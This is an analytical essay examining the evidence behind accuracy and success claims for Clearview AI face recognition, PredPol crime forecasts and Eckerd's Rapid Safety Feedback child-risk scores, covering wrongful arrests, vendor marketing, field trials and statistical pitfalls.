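Clearview told police that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups". In February 2020 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said on CNN that it was 99% accurate. The company also advertised 98% accuracy, based on a University of Washington benchmark, but the university had never verified the result. Clearview offered no research to support any of the three figures.

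Clearview told officers in a list of questions and answers that "you will almost never get a false positive" and that a photo should work even in bad lighting. But in one of its own memos, the company warned that poor light, bad angles, low resolution, hats and glasses all make a correct match less likely, and that users should examine such results more carefully. POGO's *Face Recognition Is Far from the Sci-Fi Super-Tool Its Sellers Claim* compares the two documents. POGO, a watchdog group that wants strict limits on the technology, also collected statements from eight police departments that had been disappointed with the app.

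Several of those departments had run their own small tests of the app by searching for people they knew. Police in Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, ran photos of two known people and got nothing useful. Staff in Eugene, Oregon, volunteered as test subjects and found the app "very inaccurate". A detective in Aberdeen, North Carolina, said it worked with good pictures taken directly from Facebook but was inconclusive unless the image was great, "unlike 90% of video surveillance we obtain". In Fort Wayne, Indiana, which was paying $4,000 a year for the app, a lieutenant couldn't recall a case that had depended on it.

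These complaints come from officers who chose to answer reporters, and POGO picked the unfavourable ones, so, like the company's success stories, they can't be used to estimate how often the app works. They mostly describe searches that found nothing, which wastes an officer's time but doesn't put anyone in jail. False positives are more dangerous, and BuzzFeed found some of those too. In Forest Park, the app correctly identified a woman who had stolen an engagement ring but also returned three other Black people who had nothing to do with the theft. A source who ran more than 30 searches for BuzzFeed, several of them with computer-generated faces, twice got real people as matches for the generated faces.

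Toronto police detectives used Clearview AI trial accounts from October 2019 until February 2020, when the chief ordered them to stop. According to ID Tech, a trade publication, 115 officers uploaded more than 2,800 photos, many of them tests, and used the app in 84 investigations. The app advanced 25 of those investigations, or 30%. CBC News' *Toronto police used Clearview AI facial recognition software in 84 investigations* reported, citing an internal review, that officers identified or located four suspects, 12 victims and two witnesses.

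New Zealand's police had much less success. New Zealand Police (2020) recorded 133 test searches and 49 searches with real case data, and the users noted no positive results. A senior officer, Tom Fitzgerald, gave RNZ (2020) slightly different numbers and mentioned one successful match, of a person whose photo was already in the media. "We've proven Clearview didn't work," Fitzgerald said, in a remark the NZ Herald also reported. The real searches involved only about five suspects, too few to prove that. But the New Zealand police had good reason to stop, and they learned more from their small test about how well Clearview worked on their own cases than they could have from Toronto's 30%.

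### The standards institute's tests

Clearview's evidence has improved since then. It first submitted its algorithm to NIST in 2021, for the one-to-one test, although police use the app for one-to-many searches. Biometric Update reported that Clearview had the best result among American vendors on "wild photos", which are taken outside controlled conditions. Clearview then entered the one-to-many test. *Consecutive NIST Tests Confirm Superiority of Clearview AI's Facial Recognition Platform*, a company announcement, reported 99.85% accuracy on mugshots in a gallery of 12 million photos.

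NIST has since tested a newer version, submitted in June 2024, with a gallery of 1.6 million people. The miss rate here is the share of searches in which the right person was in the gallery but did not come first in the results.

| Photo used for the search | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Frontal mugshot | 0.08% |
| Border-crossing photo, searched against visa photos | 0.12% |
| Webcam picture taken at booking | 0.74% |
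| Profile mugshot | 4.4% |
| Kiosk photo, searched against visa photos | 4.9% |

Clearview's algorithm did well, ranking 66th of 547 on frontal mugshots and 20th of 478 on profiles. But none of the five kinds of photo is a frame from a shop's security camera. The miss rate for profiles is 55 times the rate for frontal mugshots, even though police also took the profiles deliberately, in a room, with the person close to the camera. NIST warned in 2020 that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people and that accuracy would decline in other conditions. The one-to-one result on wild photos suggests that Clearview handles informal pictures better than most competitors, but it isn't an error rate for searching billions of faces with a blurry photo.

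The size of the gallery matters too. NIST tested the algorithm at a threshold where 0.3% of searches returned a wrong face when the right person wasn't in the gallery. If false matches increased in proportion to the number of faces, searching 3 billion images at the same threshold would return between five and six wrong faces per search. That estimate is rough, since many of the images show the same people and Clearview would surely choose a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold also hides more correct matches, which may partly explain why officers with poor footage so often got no results.

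### Abused children

Clearview's strongest success stories involve child victims. Biometric Update's *Victim identification officer says Clearview facial recognition biggest breakthrough*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that police in Indiana used the app to identify 14 of 21 victims in one offender's images. This let them contact the victims and ask whether they wanted to make statements. The officer in the headline is a Canadian specialist who spoke anonymously. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and police in Wisconsin and North Carolina also told BuzzFeed that they had used the app in cases involving child predators.

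There are good reasons to take these stories seriously. The Indiana account includes the number of victims police were looking for, so it gives a success rate for that case, 67%, and not just a total. In Toronto, 12 of the 18 people whom officers identified or located were victims. A search of the open web can find victims who appear in no police database. A wrong lead also does less harm in a search for victims, because it should send an officer to ask a family questions, not to make an arrest.

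Agencies have used stories about hurt children to justify much wider use of Clearview, and experiments suggest that people find this kind of story the hardest to weigh against statistics. Canada's national police force, the RCMP, said publicly that its use of Clearview was limited and mainly meant to find and rescue victims of online sexual abuse. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the force could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of its searches.

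Clearview AI still uses rescues in its advertising. *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation* (2026), a sponsored press release from October, announces that an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force located 34 children and teenagers. A buyer can't tell from that total how many children the police were looking for, or how many of the 34 they would have found by phoning relatives.

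Measuring the tool's success rate would not be difficult. An agency could take a few hundred solved cases in which DNA, fingerprints or other evidence had settled who was in the photo, run the photos through the app, and count how often it returned the right person, the wrong person or nobody. Some of the photos should show people who are probably not in the database, since those searches reveal the false positives. Clearview could also pick 400 real searches at random and follow each one to its outcome, which would give the success rate to within about five percentage points. Measuring how much the app adds would require comparing these results with similar cases investigated without it.

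### Wrongful arrests

In 2021 Ton-That said there had been "no reported wrongful arrests" related to Clearview, and BuzzFeed found no evidence of any. By 2026 Yu and Wessler had compiled a list for the ACLU of 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a face search, mostly without naming the software. At least two wrongful arrests since 2021 involved Clearview. One, the arrest of a homeless man by Miami police in 2023, isn't on the ACLU's list but is described in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The other is the arrest of Angela Lipps.

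In 2025 police in West Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a fake identity card in a bank fraud. They ran the photo on the card through Clearview, to which the city had paid $1,000 in 2020, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department*. The app suggested Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but shared the lead with detectives in neighbouring Fargo, who were working on similar cases. The Fargo detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also run the surveillance photos through Clearview, their police chief said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

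Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail, part of it possibly because of an unrelated probation matter in Tennessee. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the crimes, and the authorities dismissed the charges just before Christmas. In September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

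The software searched for the face on the card and may have matched it correctly, but a fraudster can put anybody's face on a card. Even a perfect score in NIST's tests would not have protected Lipps, because the detectives misunderstood what the match showed. The chief also said that Fargo's police executives hadn't known that West Fargo had bought the system and would not have allowed its use. The criminologist Ian Adams, quoted in Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, said police were adopting new technology so quickly that "all agencies really have to rely on is vendor promises", though Adams added that most such mistakes also involve people not doing their jobs.

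In other cases the police had clear reasons for doubt. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over frauds committed in Maryland while she was in Oklahoma. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition and sent back her name. The detectives apparently never learned who had run the search or with what software.

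Fourteen arrests aren't enough to calculate an error rate either, since nobody knows how many searches police have run. The true number of such arrests is probably higher, because defendants often don't find out that police ran a search. In emails from 2019, an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Florida whether to name Clearview in reports or "keep it vague", and the colleague answered that a general phrase about investigative techniques would do.

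Courts and legislatures have begun to limit arrests based on face recognition. Detroit agreed in a settlement that its officers would no longer seek arrest warrants based only on a face match and a photo lineup, and Indiana passed a law with a similar limit. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over a 2024 arrest for check fraud, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) does not name the software. The detective denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, the department's policy already allowed officers to use face matches only as leads.

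### Clearview in 2026

Governments have kept buying Clearview's app despite all this. ICE signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020, and in July 2026 Tim Cushing, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, described the agency as still "throwing money at" Clearview. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a US federal agency, published a notice that it intended to buy six accounts for missing-person investigations from the company without competition. According to Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026), the bureau's records show that the app had already been running there for months. Use also came before purchase at the University of Illinois Chicago seven years earlier.

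Clearview's legal troubles are mostly about privacy, not accuracy. Ton-That has argued that the company only searches public information, as a search engine does, and that the First Amendment protects this. But a settlement with the ACLU bars Clearview from offering its database to most private businesses, which leaves government as its main market in the United States. In Britain it is contesting a fine from the data protection regulator. It argues that its technology doesn't monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

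Clearview has also built a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates, according to Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026). This could help an officer check a lead, for example by showing that the person lives in another state. But if the match is wrong, the officer may get a detailed and accurate file on the wrong person.

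## PredPol: police departments contracted to promote a crime forecast

PredPol, a California company that sold forecasts of where crime would happen, used its contracts to get police departments to recommend its software. Clearview had relied on individual officers to recommend its app to their bosses. PredPol launched in 2012, and by 2015 almost sixty US cities were using it, according to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023). The contracts that reporters obtained for Vice's *Dozens of Cities Have Secretly Experimented With Predictive Policing Software* ranged in price from $4,500 a year to $120,000 for three years. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023.

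### How the forecast worked

A police department sent PredPol a running feed of its crime reports, with the type, time and place of each crime. The software divided the city into 500-foot squares, estimated the risk of crime in each one for the coming shift, and marked the riskiest squares on a map. PredPol told officers to "get in the box" between calls, for about six minutes per hour. Unlike the Palantir software in New Orleans, PredPol's did not score individual people.

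The model comes from the study of earthquakes. A region has a background rate of tremors, and each earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Crime can follow a similar pattern, for example when burglars return to a street where they have succeeded. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the rate of crime in a box at time *t* as

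λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

μ is the background rate, which the software estimates from a year of crime reports. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the box, at time *tᵢ*. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the boost fades. Suppose θ is 0.2, ω is 0.1 per day, and a box normally has 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year. A burglary there doubles the rate to 0.04, and after a week about half of the increase is gone.

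PredPol's map changed slowly. In one Los Angeles police division, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. PredPol mostly sent officers back to the same high-crime blocks. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of its founders, described it as "a much more refined approach to hot spot policing", the practice of concentrating patrols where crime is most common.

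### Contracts that required praise

Alhambra, a city near Los Angeles, bought PredPol's software in 2012 for $27,500. Its contract required officials to "provide testimonials, as requested by PredPol", to introduce the company to other agencies and host their visitors, and to take part in joint press conferences and trade shows. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* quotes these terms from an SF Weekly investigation, which found that PredPol made similar demands of other departments.

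A chief who praised the software at one of these events may have been sincere, but officials from other cities couldn't know that the chief's city had promised the praise before it had any results.

Some of the company's other marketing was also misleading. A 2013 slide listed San Francisco among its "current and near term deployments", although the city's police had not signed a contract. Their chief information officer, Susan Merritt, had asked whether the software could forecast homicides, the department's priority, and a PredPol representative admitted it couldn't.

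PredPol's website had a page titled "Proven Results", where the company used a chart to claim that crime in Foothill, a division of the Los Angeles police, had fallen 13% from the year before. The drop was about one crime a day. The chart had no comparison group, and its data stopped in May 2012.

The website also quoted Larry Brown, a police sergeant in Plainfield, New Jersey, on a restaurant robbery: "PredPol prediction and robbery was 10 ft. away." Brown claimed to train more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. But David Guarino, a captain in the same department, didn't recognise the incident and doubted that officers had used the software much, "if at all", according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

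Santa Cruz, California, was PredPol's most famous example. Its police began testing the method in July 2011. The New York Times soon described officers going to a parking garage because a computer had predicted car burglaries there, in a passage quoted in Make's *News From The Future*. Zach Friend, the department's crime analyst, spoke to the Times about the test. He later ran PredPol's media strategy, according to e-flux's *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*.

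In November 2011, about four months after the test began, Time magazine named the programme one of the year's 50 best inventions. Crime in Santa Cruz rose by 20% in 2012, from 580 incidents to 697, then fell sharply in 2013. Techdirt points out that anyone who credits the software with the fall must also blame it for the rise. In June 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing, but other cities cannot learn from the award or the ban whether the forecasts worked.

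### The founders' trials

The trials that Mohler and colleagues published are much better evidence than the charts, because they compared the software with the maps that police analysts were already making. The researchers were not neutral, though. Two of the seven had founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers, and the other two worked for the police forces in the study.

The researchers measured accuracy with a silent trial, in which a tool runs on live cases but its output is hidden from staff, so it can be scored without affecting anyone. In two districts of Kent, England, the software and an analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift for 58 days, and patrols saw neither set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method on days when patrols were using the other one's map.

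| District | Crimes inside the software's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Crimes expected in random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

PredPol advertised that it predicted twice as much crime as experienced analysts, which was true in Los Angeles. But more than 95% of the crimes in the city's Southwest police division happened outside the areas it flagged.

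The researchers also tested whether the maps reduced crime in three Los Angeles divisions. Each day, the software and an analyst each made a map, and then a random draw decided which one patrols would get. The maps looked identical, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. Over 510 days, each additional 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the software's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant.

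The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers randomly assigned the maps but not the time officers spent patrolling the boxes. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare, which happens more on quiet days. Crime would therefore look lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols had no effect.

The random draw does allow a direct comparison between software days and analyst days. In Foothill, police recorded 346 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on the 62 software days, and 347 on the 62 analyst days. A real difference of a few percent could easily go undetected with counts this small, but the trial doesn't establish that the software's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did. PredPol's chart of the 13% drop in Foothill apparently covers the same months. If so, patrols were following an analyst's map on half of those days.

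### A natural experiment

Jabri, an economist, studied an unnamed US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019 its police added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the boxes officers received. The software kept calculating boxes for the old list, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare the same kind of box with and without instructions to patrol it, adjusting for each box's crime history.

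The instructions prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, a reduction of nearly a third from the average of 9.3. The true number prevented could be anywhere from almost zero to almost six. Crime didn't rise in the eight surrounding boxes, so offenders apparently weren't just moving nearby. Jabri also had no record of where officers actually went.

The benefits came with a wider racial gap in arrests. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell for white people but not for Black people. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents also seemed to rise, although the evidence is weaker. Officers have a lot of discretion over traffic stops, so sending more officers to a street can lead to more arrests there even if people drive no differently.

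### Where the boxes fell

In January 2021, reporters from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found millions of PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server linked from the Los Angeles police website. With the news site Gizmodo, they analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies. The software tended to predict more crime in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. A few neighbourhoods received more than 11,000 predictions, while many whiter and richer ones received none for years.

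PredPol replied that its predictions mirrored reported crime and helped protect the people most at risk. Singal similarly argues in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* that Black Americans are victims of crime much more often than white Americans, so a forecast based on reported crime should reflect that. This is a good objection because a map that spread patrols evenly would take protection away from people who need it.

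White victims are less likely than Black and Latino victims to report violent crime to the police, according to federal surveys, so crime reports probably understate crime in white neighbourhoods. In a 2018 study, PredPol's founders calculated that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones. They also tried a version that spread the predictions more evenly, but it was less accurate. PredPol did not send the study to its customers, saying that the founders had done it independently of the company, and did not change the software.

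Four departments also ignored PredPol's advice not to predict drug crimes, records of which depend heavily on where police choose to look.

### Plainfield's accidental silent trial

Plainfield, the department in Sergeant Brown's testimonial, was the only one of the 38 to give reporters more than a few days of records on where its officers had been. They had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. The department had paid $20,500 for the first year of the software but, according to officials, never used the forecasts to direct patrols. This was close to an unintended silent trial, in which forecasts are made but not acted on.

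The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined the 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 that no officer had visited. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type in that box during that shift, and it drew the boxes slightly too large, which favoured the software. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5%, were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. Many victims never call the police, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher.

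These figures were bound to be low, because the software issued 80 predictions a day in a city that reported about one such crime a day. If each crime could match only one box, even a perfect forecaster making that many predictions would have been right just 1.4% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The reporters judged this slightly better than picking locations at random.

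PredPol knew about the problem. Police in Elgin, Illinois, a city about twice Plainfield's size, told the company after signing up that their officers doubted the forecasts. PredPol warned them only then that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

### How the results fit together

Most of PredPol's boxes contained no crime, even in the founders' own trial. In Southwest Los Angeles, the software drew about 4,680 boxes over 117 days, and 46 crimes happened inside them, a precision of about 1%. Jabri's figure of 9.3 crimes per 1,000 boxes is similar. The claim from the founders' trial that PredPol was twice as accurate as an analyst was true, and so was The Markup's report that it was right less than 1% of the time.

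Patrols can still prevent crime when nearly every box is empty. An officer who passes through many riskier-than-average streets will occasionally deter someone, which is probably what happened in Jabri's study. Jabri compared boxes with and without patrols, so the result is mainly evidence that police presence deters crime in high-crime places. It doesn't show whether a city needed PredPol to find those places.

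In the founders' trial, the software beat simple maps of the previous three or seven days' crimes. The trial did not compare it with a map of the past year's crimes, which a department can make from its own records. That would have been a stronger competitor, because the software's boxes hardly moved. Police chief Ana Lalley of Elgin wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

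The racial findings are also consistent with the fall in crime. The boxes were mostly in neighbourhoods where people reported more crime, and once officers were there, the benefits and the arrests were unevenly distributed. In Plainfield, the software couldn't have reduced crime because hardly anyone used it.

### New York's demonstration project

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) tested PredPol's forecasts before deciding whether to buy them. It published a notice about a "demonstration project" in June 2015 and sent PredPol its conditions that September. PredPol would make forecasts from data the department supplied, for 30 to 90 days, at no charge and with no guarantee of a contract. The NYPD (2015) called its confidentiality agreements non-negotiable.

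The NYPD's trial of PredPol was also free, but the department controlled it, so PredPol couldn't choose its best city or month. The Brennan Center (2021), a legal research and advocacy group, learned from police records that the department compared PredPol's accuracy with that of two other vendors, Azavea and KeyStats, between April and June 2016. The department then decided to build its own algorithm instead. Internal NYPD notes describe that algorithm as more accurate than hot spot maps for shootings and for all the major crimes the department compared. However, the police were evaluating their own algorithm, and a more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee less crime.

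Other cities could have used the results, but the police kept them secret. When the Brennan Center sued for the records in December 2016, the department argued that details of the tests could reveal vendors' trade secrets. It began releasing documents in November 2018, after a court ruling. By then Plainfield had been receiving predictions for most of a year without using them.

### Experiments on the public

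Joh (2025) argues in *Police Technology Experiments* that departments like these are experimenting on people, because they adopt unproven tools to see whether the tools work. These experiments aren't subject to the rules that apply to other research on humans. Medical researchers in the United States usually need an outside review and their subjects' consent. They also have to weigh the risks against the benefits and avoid putting the burden on people who are already disadvantaged. Police departments often start their experiments without a hypothesis, a protocol or a measure of success.

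Joh's main examples are other police programmes. Chicago kept a list of people it considered likely to shoot someone or be shot. An evaluation of the 2013 pilot found that it didn't seem to have reduced gun violence, but the police used four more versions without evaluating any of them. In Los Angeles, a programme called LASER gave people points for, among other things, each recent contact with police, so officers could raise someone's score by stopping that person again. The programme's goals changed so much over time that the city's inspector general could not tell whether it had worked.

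The argument fits most of PredPol's customers well. Local advocates in at least six cities didn't know that their police used the software, so residents could hardly have agreed to it. The argument fits Los Angeles less well, because the founders' trial there had a control group and published results, although nobody asked those residents either.

Joh would let police experiment, but asks for a review beforehand, a clear hypothesis and protocol, an evaluation afterwards, and an end to any tool that fails. Police try new tactics all the time, and reviewing each one could delay those that save lives, but these steps needn't take long for a product like PredPol. New York's comparison lasted about three months, and Plainfield could have compared a few weeks of forecasts with its own crime reports before paying anything.

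When PredPol's successor closed in 2023, its customers moved to SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, which also hired its engineers. SoundThinking did not buy the crime prediction code, and a senior executive told The Markup that the company "was not interested" in it.

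## Rapid Safety Feedback: scoring children's risk of death in Illinois

Rapid Safety Feedback ranked children by how closely their cases resembled those of children who had died. Eckerd, a Florida nonprofit that runs child welfare services, developed it with Mindshare Technology, a data company in Tampa. Agencies in other states adopted it after hearing that children in one Florida county's child welfare system had stopped dying.

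### The Florida story

From 2009 to 2011, nine children died from maltreatment in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa. All were under three, and in eight cases child protection workers already had an open file on the family. In January 2012, Florida's child welfare department decided not to renew the contract of the local organisation in charge. A regional director called the deaths "the driving force" behind the decision, according to Florida's Children First's *Death toll rises to nine on Hillsborough Kids' watch*. Eckerd won the replacement contract, worth $65.5 million a year. The head of the department said that not every death reflected bad practice and that Eckerd had given the better presentation, according to Florida's Children First's *Eckerd Youth Alternatives gets child protection contract in Hillsborough County*.

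Eckerd's senior quality director told a committee of Congress that after Eckerd took over in July 2012, its staff studied the nine deaths and then read the files of all 1,500 open cases in the county (Lindert, 2016). They found that the fatal cases had features in common, such as a child under three, young parents, a parent's unmarried partner in the home, and drug abuse or domestic violence. They also found weaknesses in the casework, including poor safety plans and home visits that were too rare or superficial.

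The programme started in January 2013. Every day, Mindshare's software compared the county's cases with past ones and flagged the cases that most resembled those that had ended badly. An Eckerd reviewer then read each flagged case's file with a list of questions about the casework. If the answers were worrying, the reviewer met the caseworker and supervisor the same day to agree on changes, and kept following up until the risks were gone, the case closed or the child turned three. A new agency could expect to pay about $200,000 to set up the programme and $90,000 a year after that.

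An Eckerd executive called for national funding in 2014, telling a federal commission on child abuse deaths that "the outcomes speak for themselves: zero child deaths" (WUSF, *Panel Told FL Child Death Reform Not Enough*, 2014). Two years later, Lindert told Congress there had been no maltreatment deaths "in the population served by Eckerd" during the programme's first three years.

Whether that claim is true depends on which deaths count. The commission's final report, which Lindert attached to the testimony, made the claim only for the children whom the programme targeted. A footnote mentioned four infants who died in Hillsborough County in 2015 outside the programme. Two died while the sheriff's office was still investigating their families, and two died in unsafe sleeping conditions, which the sheriff did not classify as abuse or neglect. The Chicago Tribune later found at least five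 children who had died under Eckerd's supervision in 2015 and 2016. Eckerd answered that four of those deaths were accidental or natural. The fifth was an alleged murder by a foster mother, and that child had never had a Rapid Safety Feedback assessment, according to Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017).

The claim of zero seems to hold for abuse deaths among the children the programme reviewed, but it fails when all children in Eckerd's care are counted. Officials also had some discretion over what counted as abuse. Several speakers at the 2014 hearing said Florida's reporting rules made it impossible to tell accurately which deaths were due to abuse or neglect.

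### Why three quiet years are weak evidence

Killings of small children are so rare that the number can vary widely between periods even when nothing has changed. If the deaths are independent and a county averages *m* of them every three years, the chance of a three-year period with none is e^(−*m*), where e is about 2.718.

| Average deaths in three years | Chance of none in a given three years |
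|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 61% |

Nine deaths was almost certainly far above normal for Hillsborough County, since the state changed agencies because the number was so high. Unusually high counts tend to be followed by lower ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Three years without any deaths would be extremely unlikely if nine were normal, but they are less surprising after an unusually high count.

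If 100 counties each average 1.5 such deaths in three years, chance alone will give about seven of them four or more deaths in any three-year period. If all seven then adopt a programme that does nothing, their average will still fall back to about 1.5, and there is a more than 80% chance that at least one of them will have no deaths in the next three years. Officials elsewhere will want to know how that county went from four or more deaths to none after adopting the programme.

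Luck probably doesn't explain all of Hillsborough's improvement. A county that averaged 1.5 deaths every three years would see nine or more in only about one three-year period out of 36,000, so either Hillsborough's normal rate was higher or something was badly wrong in those years. If the old agency was at fault, replacing it could have saved lives without any software.

Zero deaths are still some evidence that the programme worked. If the county's normal figure was three, a programme that halved the risk would be about 4.5 times as likely to produce zero deaths as one that did nothing. That is modest evidence, and it is weaker still because Eckerd probably would not have built its sales pitch on Hillsborough if two children had died there in 2014.

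The Florida record also doesn't show how much of any effect came from the score and how much from the case reviews. Within about a year the county got a new agency, a review of every open case, a list of flagged children, and coaching for caseworkers. Richard Wexler runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), a group that thinks agencies take too many children from their parents. He said the county had also hired more caseworkers and that Florida had changed its guidance on which deaths to label as maltreatment. GCN, a trade publication on government technology, reported his objections in 2016.

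Lindert did not give the software sole credit either. Lindert told the commission that a list of risky cases only identifies the train that is coming, and that the agency still needs a way to switch the track. The gains Eckerd could measure directly were in casework. By its own figures, for example, supervisory reviews improved by 35% and safety plans by 25%. Eckerd could have tested what the score added by having its reviewers read some files chosen by the software and others chosen at random, without telling them which were which, and then comparing how often each set contained a child in danger.

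### How the tool reached Illinois

The commission's final report, published in March 2016, included Hillsborough County as a case study and noted that the commission endorsed no product. Eckerd Kids, as the organisation was then called, announced that the report had described its approach as "innovative". A commission in Los Angeles County had already recommended the tool. *Los Angeles Eyes Florida's Child Fatality Prevention System*, in the Chronicle of Social Change, had told readers there that Hillsborough had seen no abuse or neglect deaths since the programme began.

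By May 2016, Eckerd was working to set up the programme in Oklahoma, Maine, Alaska, Illinois and Connecticut. Lindert told Congress that Eckerd was also arranging an independent evaluation to find out whether the results could be repeated elsewhere. The five states therefore signed up before anyone knew whether the results would carry over. Oklahoma was the most careful of them, at least on paper, since it began with a pilot in one county, which Eckerd helped to pay for. Oklahoma's director cited "promising results in Florida" but warned that the tool was not foolproof.

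Illinois paid about $366,000 for Rapid Safety Feedback, according to the Associated Press (2017). *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes an earlier Tribune story that put the contract at $375,000. In its submission to the state's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS), Eckerd called its accomplishments in Hillsborough County "remarkable".

The department's director, George Sheldon, had run Florida's child welfare department until 2011 and arrived in Illinois in 2015. He had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida and had endorsed Mindshare on its website. In Illinois, he hired an Eckerd executive for a senior post at $125,000 a year. The executive did not supervise Eckerd's contract and returned to Eckerd after a year.

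No other company got to compete for the work. The Tribune reported that two inspectors general found the department guilty of mismanagement for classifying the Eckerd deal as a grant when it was a no-bid contract. That let the department avoid the state's bidding rules, so nobody could know whether a local company would have done the job for less. The published summary in the Illinois Office of Executive Inspector General's *FY18 Annual Report* includes three such contracts but doesn't name the companies. Its separate conflict-of-interest finding against Sheldon concerned a different consultant. Sheldon said it was smart to use experts from Florida who had earned trust there, and that Eckerd and Mindshare had a good national reputation. They did, and much of it came from Hillsborough County.

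In December 2016, Morisy (2016) filed a public records request, *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, asking the department for any study of the accuracy of the software's predictions. The department sent a response letter and its contracts with Eckerd for two fiscal years, but no separate study.

### 4,100 children at 90% or more

In Illinois, the software scored children from 1 to 100 after the state's abuse hotline received a report about them. The department said publicly that the score rated a child's risk of being killed or severely injured in the next two years. According to the Tribune, more than 4,100 children got 90% or higher, and 369 children, all under nine, got 100%. Caseworkers said the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed them.

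These could not have been real probabilities. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or severe injury, about 3,700 of them would be dead or badly hurt within two years. Los Angeles County has roughly four-fifths of Illinois's population. Between 2012 and 2016, about 1,200 children there whose families the authorities had investigated died, nearly died or suffered another critical incident, an average of fewer than 500 every two years.

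Meanwhile, the software did not flag some children who later died. Semaj Crosby, 17 months old, did not have a high score and died in April 2017 after at least ten investigations. Itachi Boyle, 22 months old, died a month later after eight investigations. Sheldon left that summer, and in December the new director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

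Eckerd, by then renamed Eckerd Connects, defended the model in *Response to Chicago Tribune story*. It said Illinois had admitted supplying data with multiple errors, and that better data would have given different results. According to Eckerd, a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe harm and was never a forecast that the child would die. Eckerd admitted that the wording on the department's portal was confusing and said it had corrected it. It said only trained reviewers were supposed to see the scores, which they would use to decide which files to read. It added that 4,100 cases were under 3% of the more than 150,000 the software had analysed over two years.

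Some of this is convincing. The Tribune found many data-entry errors in the records of two of the death cases, and the system did not link investigations of a child to those of siblings or other adults in the home. State rules also required the department to erase reports that investigators had judged unfounded, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children*, so part of a family's history could be missing. Even a badly labelled score can rank children in a useful order. If the department had sent only the top 3% of cases to experienced reviewers, as in Florida, the number of alerts might have been manageable.

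But Eckerd didn't say in its reply how many of the 4,100 children later came to serious harm or how many harmed children were outside that group, and those figures would settle the matter. The deaths of two or three children with low scores don't show how often the tool missed, and the 3% figure shows only that the list was short.

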